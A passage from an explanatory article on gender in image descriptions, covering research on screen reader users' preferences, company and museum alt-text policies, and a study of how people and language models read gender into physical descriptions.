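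These figures are seven years old and mostly concern face classifiers, but *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) still cites them as evidence of bias in automatic gender recognition. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have made the same comparison for captioning models. Their gap could be smaller, since they can write "person" and recent ones make few errors when scored against perceived gender. But better image recognition can't fully solve the problem, because a photograph doesn't show how people identify.

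People also have difficulty telling gender from appearance. *Gender categorization and stereotypes beyond the binary* (2023) concludes that people who rely mainly on how clearly male or female a face looks probably miscategorise some transgender and gender-nonconforming people. Captions and labels written by people can therefore contain the same errors.

Scheuerman and colleagues advise companies to consider labelling features such as beards, makeup and dresses instead of classifying gender. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019) adds "long hair" to the suggested labels. It also reports that two systems disagreed about the gender of Scheuerman, who is a man.

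### What screen reader users want

Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads aloud the text on a page. For pictures, it reads the alt text, a description attached to the image. Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users for *It's Complicated*. All were people of colour, non-binary or transgender, so they could speak both as readers of descriptions and as people others often describe wrongly.

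Nineteen participants knew of times when someone had misrepresented them, usually by getting their race or gender wrong. Nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants said this had affected them badly, compared with four of the 17 people of colour (three people belonged to both groups).

Even so, participants generally wanted more information about other people's appearance than they were getting. They argued that blind people should have information comparable to the clues sighted people can pick up from a photograph. Lacking it can cause misunderstandings. One man got into an argument online with an activist without knowing she was a woman, and she told him he was talking to her in a way typical of men talking to women.

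Nineteen participants especially wanted to know about appearance when a conversation concerned identity, and 12 wanted to know so they could judge their audience or find people like themselves. But several didn't want appearance described in every caption. A sighted person may barely notice someone's gender in a picture of a birthday cake, but a caption that begins "A woman" mentions it first.

Participants wanted others to describe them in the words they used for themselves. If the describer couldn't find out those words, 24 of the 25 preferred concrete details, such as clothes and hairstyle, to identity labels. But two participants thought describers should share any assumptions they make about someone's identity, because leaving them out withholds information from blind people. A few non-binary and transgender participants also wanted descriptions to state their gender correctly, as affirmation.

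The participants disagreed more about whether AI should describe people's appearance. Six supported releasing such descriptions despite the risk of errors, nine wanted developers to deal with the risks first, and ten doubted that AI descriptions of appearance were appropriate at all. Some had tried Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that guessed age and gender. One participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, said the app had described them as a 35-year-old woman in some pictures and a 50-year-old man in others.

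The researchers recruited through activist groups, so the participants had probably thought more about these questions than most screen reader users. Their near-agreement on concrete details may not extend to other users. Earlier research reviewed in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) found that blind and low-vision users of social networks wanted to know people's gender, race and physical appearance, though preferences varied with the setting.

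### What companies and museums decided

Hanley and colleagues compare the rules of Facebook's automatic alt text with those of two US museums. To build the system, launched in 2016, Facebook had 30 people pick out the most prominent things in 200,000 photographs. It removed 103 of the 200 most frequent because they were disputed, hard to define visually or hard for an algorithm to learn. It removed "man" and "woman" because it considered gender more complex and personal than what a photograph shows. It kept "beard" and "jewelry", which can still suggest a gender.

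The descriptions were often too sparse to be useful. For a photograph of President Kennedy's car in Dallas moments before his assassination, the system produced "Ten people, car." Gendered words would hardly have improved that description, so the missing gender was only part of the problem. Facebook expanded the list to 1,200 concepts in 2021 but did not say whether its policy on gender had changed.

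The museums also use "person" by default, but they allow exceptions. Chicago's Museum of Contemporary Art permits a gendered word only if the gender is "clearly evident and verifiable". Cooper Hewitt in New York permits one if the gender is "clearly performed and/or verifiable". A describer following Cooper Hewitt's wording could call someone with long hair and a dress a "woman" from appearance alone, while Chicago's wording would also require a way to verify the gender.

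Museum staff have time to check. The Chicago museum's collection has about 2,500 pieces, whereas Facebook users were uploading around 350 million images a day.

In 2020, Google's Cloud Vision service replaced labels such as "man" and "woman" with "person", on the grounds that appearance can't establish gender. Amazon's Rekognition was still predicting "male" or "female" from faces in April 2021. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would remove gender inference from its face service.

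These decisions cover image labels and face analysis, and they haven't led to a common practice among assistants that write captions. In the fashion test, Copilot left gender out far more often than GPT-4o and Grok did.

### How neutral is "a person with long hair"?

Describing a person's features seems to give readers visual information without making a claim about identity. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) tested whether such descriptions are neutral.

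They gathered 316 short descriptions of physical features, such as "a defined waist" and "a chiseled jawline". Language models supplied 170, and 96 came from six popular novels. The other 50 came from people who looked at pictures of faces and listed the features that made them associate each person with a gender.

The researchers then asked 304 people in the US to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each feature. No rater judged the same feature for more than one gender, which kept them from comparing the genders directly. The study collected 14,706 ratings, about 16 for each combination of feature and gender.

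For each feature, the researchers calculated the average rating for each gender and a measure of how clearly the feature points to one of them:

distinctiveness = highest average − second-highest average

Suppose, using invented ratings, that "long hair" averaged 6.2 for women, 4.9 for non-binary people and 3.8 for men. Its distinctiveness would be 6.2 − 4.9 = 1.3. A feature like "brown eyes" might average close to 5 for all three, so its distinctiveness would be near zero even though people often mention it.

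Of the 316 descriptions, 53% were significantly more associated with one gender than with the others. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the threshold the researchers used. The other 47% may not be neutral, because 16 ratings per gender are too few to detect small differences.

The figure doesn't estimate how many descriptions in ordinary captions suggest a gender. Fifty of the descriptions came from people who were looking for signs of gender, which probably raised the share. Among those fifty, features that raters found likely for women tended to be rated unlikely for men, with a correlation of −0.61. Among the descriptions from novels, the correlation was +0.27, so features rated likely for women were often rated likely for men too.

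Another limit of the ratings is that they measure how likely people are to mention a feature for a given gender, while a reader of a caption has to infer the gender from the feature. Bayes' rule connects the two. With the earlier invented figures for hair, a reader who starts with even odds and reads "a person with long hair" should think there is a 93% chance that the person is a woman. A reader may picture a woman even though the caption avoids the word.

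Fiction shows a similar pattern. Wan and colleagues trained a model to predict the human ratings and applied it to descriptions of characters in 100 works of fiction from before 1923. The model tended to rate the features of male characters as male and those of female characters as female. A captioning model could likewise reveal a gender through the features it mentions, for example if it described hair mainly in pictures of women.

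### How language models rated the same descriptions

Wan and colleagues put the same question to 16 language models and compared their answers with the human averages. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest, with an average correlation of 0.67 across the three genders. GPT-OSS-20B was last, at 0.17. The table shows the correlations for some of the others:

| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
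| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Models generally matched the human ratings less closely for men than for women. They also gave fewer very high ratings than people did, so they captured only part of the strength of the associations.

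Instruction tuning usually brought the models' ratings closer to the human ones without making them better at identifying which features people associate with a gender. For non-binary people, Qwen2.5-14B's typical error fell from 1.55 points to 0.77, but its correlation with the human ratings stayed at 0.56, so the tuning had mostly corrected the general level of the ratings.

Some models declined to answer, most often about non-binary people. One reply was that non-binary people "can have any eye shape, just like anyone else". Nearly all the refusals came from Gemini 3 Flash and instruction-tuned open models. Some models expressed a refusal by giving the lowest rating, 1, which means that nobody would say a non-binary person had the feature. A response meant to avoid a stereotype could therefore look like a strong opinion.

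The models received only text, so these results don't show how they would caption a picture. The results do suggest that a neutral caption may not stay neutral if another model rewrites it. For example, a model that expands "a person with long hair" into a paragraph could add "she".

### Five ways to describe the man on the pier

The options differ in what they get wrong and for whom:

| Option | Possible caption | Main problem |
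|---|---|---|
| State a gender | "A woman standing on a pier" | Contradicts the man and hides that it is a guess |
| Hedge | "A person, probably a woman, standing on a pier" | Still suggests the wrong gender |
| Describe features | "A person with long hair and a grey raincoat, seen from behind" | Readers may still picture a woman |
| Use his own account | "Daniel, a man with long hair, standing on a pier" | Requires information that the picture doesn't contain |
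| Omit gender and features | "A person standing on a pier" | Leaves out details that sighted people can see |

Hedging at least shows readers that a description is uncertain, but it can make captions tedious. Facebook tried reporting a confidence level with each item in its alt text but dropped the idea because users found it "cumbersome and hard to interpret". Instead, it began every description with "Image may contain", which doesn't show which items are doubtful.

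A model could also state a gender only above a confidence threshold. Facebook required about 80% confidence for the concepts it kept, and up to 98% for a few sensitive ones. In the earlier sample of 300 people, a model that used only hair length would be 87.5% confident that a long-haired person was a woman and 86.4% confident that a short-haired person was a man. An 80% threshold would prevent none of the 40 errors, and a 98% threshold would make every caption gender-neutral. No threshold could separate the ten long-haired men from the 70 long-haired women, because the model would be equally confident about all 80. The model would need another cue, such as a face or a beard.

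Describing features works better when the caption includes enough of them. Hanley and colleagues point out that a single detail, such as red nail polish, can seem more important in a caption than in the picture. "Long hair and a full beard" would correct the impression that "long hair" gives alone. The man on the pier has no visible beard, but readers know from "seen from behind" that his face isn't visible, so they have reason not to rely too heavily on his hair.

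The person's own account of their gender is the only option in the table that can reliably be right. Bennett and colleagues' participants suggested that social networks could take pronouns from people's profiles, with their permission. *Fairness through Feedback* also argues that gender recognition systems should take feedback from the people they classify. But some people don't want everyone who sees a photograph to know their gender, and a stranger's picture usually doesn't come with that information. Using facial recognition to find it would create a new privacy problem.

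Leaving gender out avoids wrong gendered words in the caption, but a user can still ask "Is this a man or a woman?" and get a guess, as the forced-choice tests showed. It also leaves gender out for every reader, whatever detail they want. Cooper Hewitt offers a short description and a longer one that visitors can choose to hear, and some of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed wanted similar control over the amount of detail. For the pier picture, the short version could be "A person standing on a pier", and the longer one could add the hair, the raincoat and the view from behind. If the man posted the picture himself, either version could use the gender term he chose.
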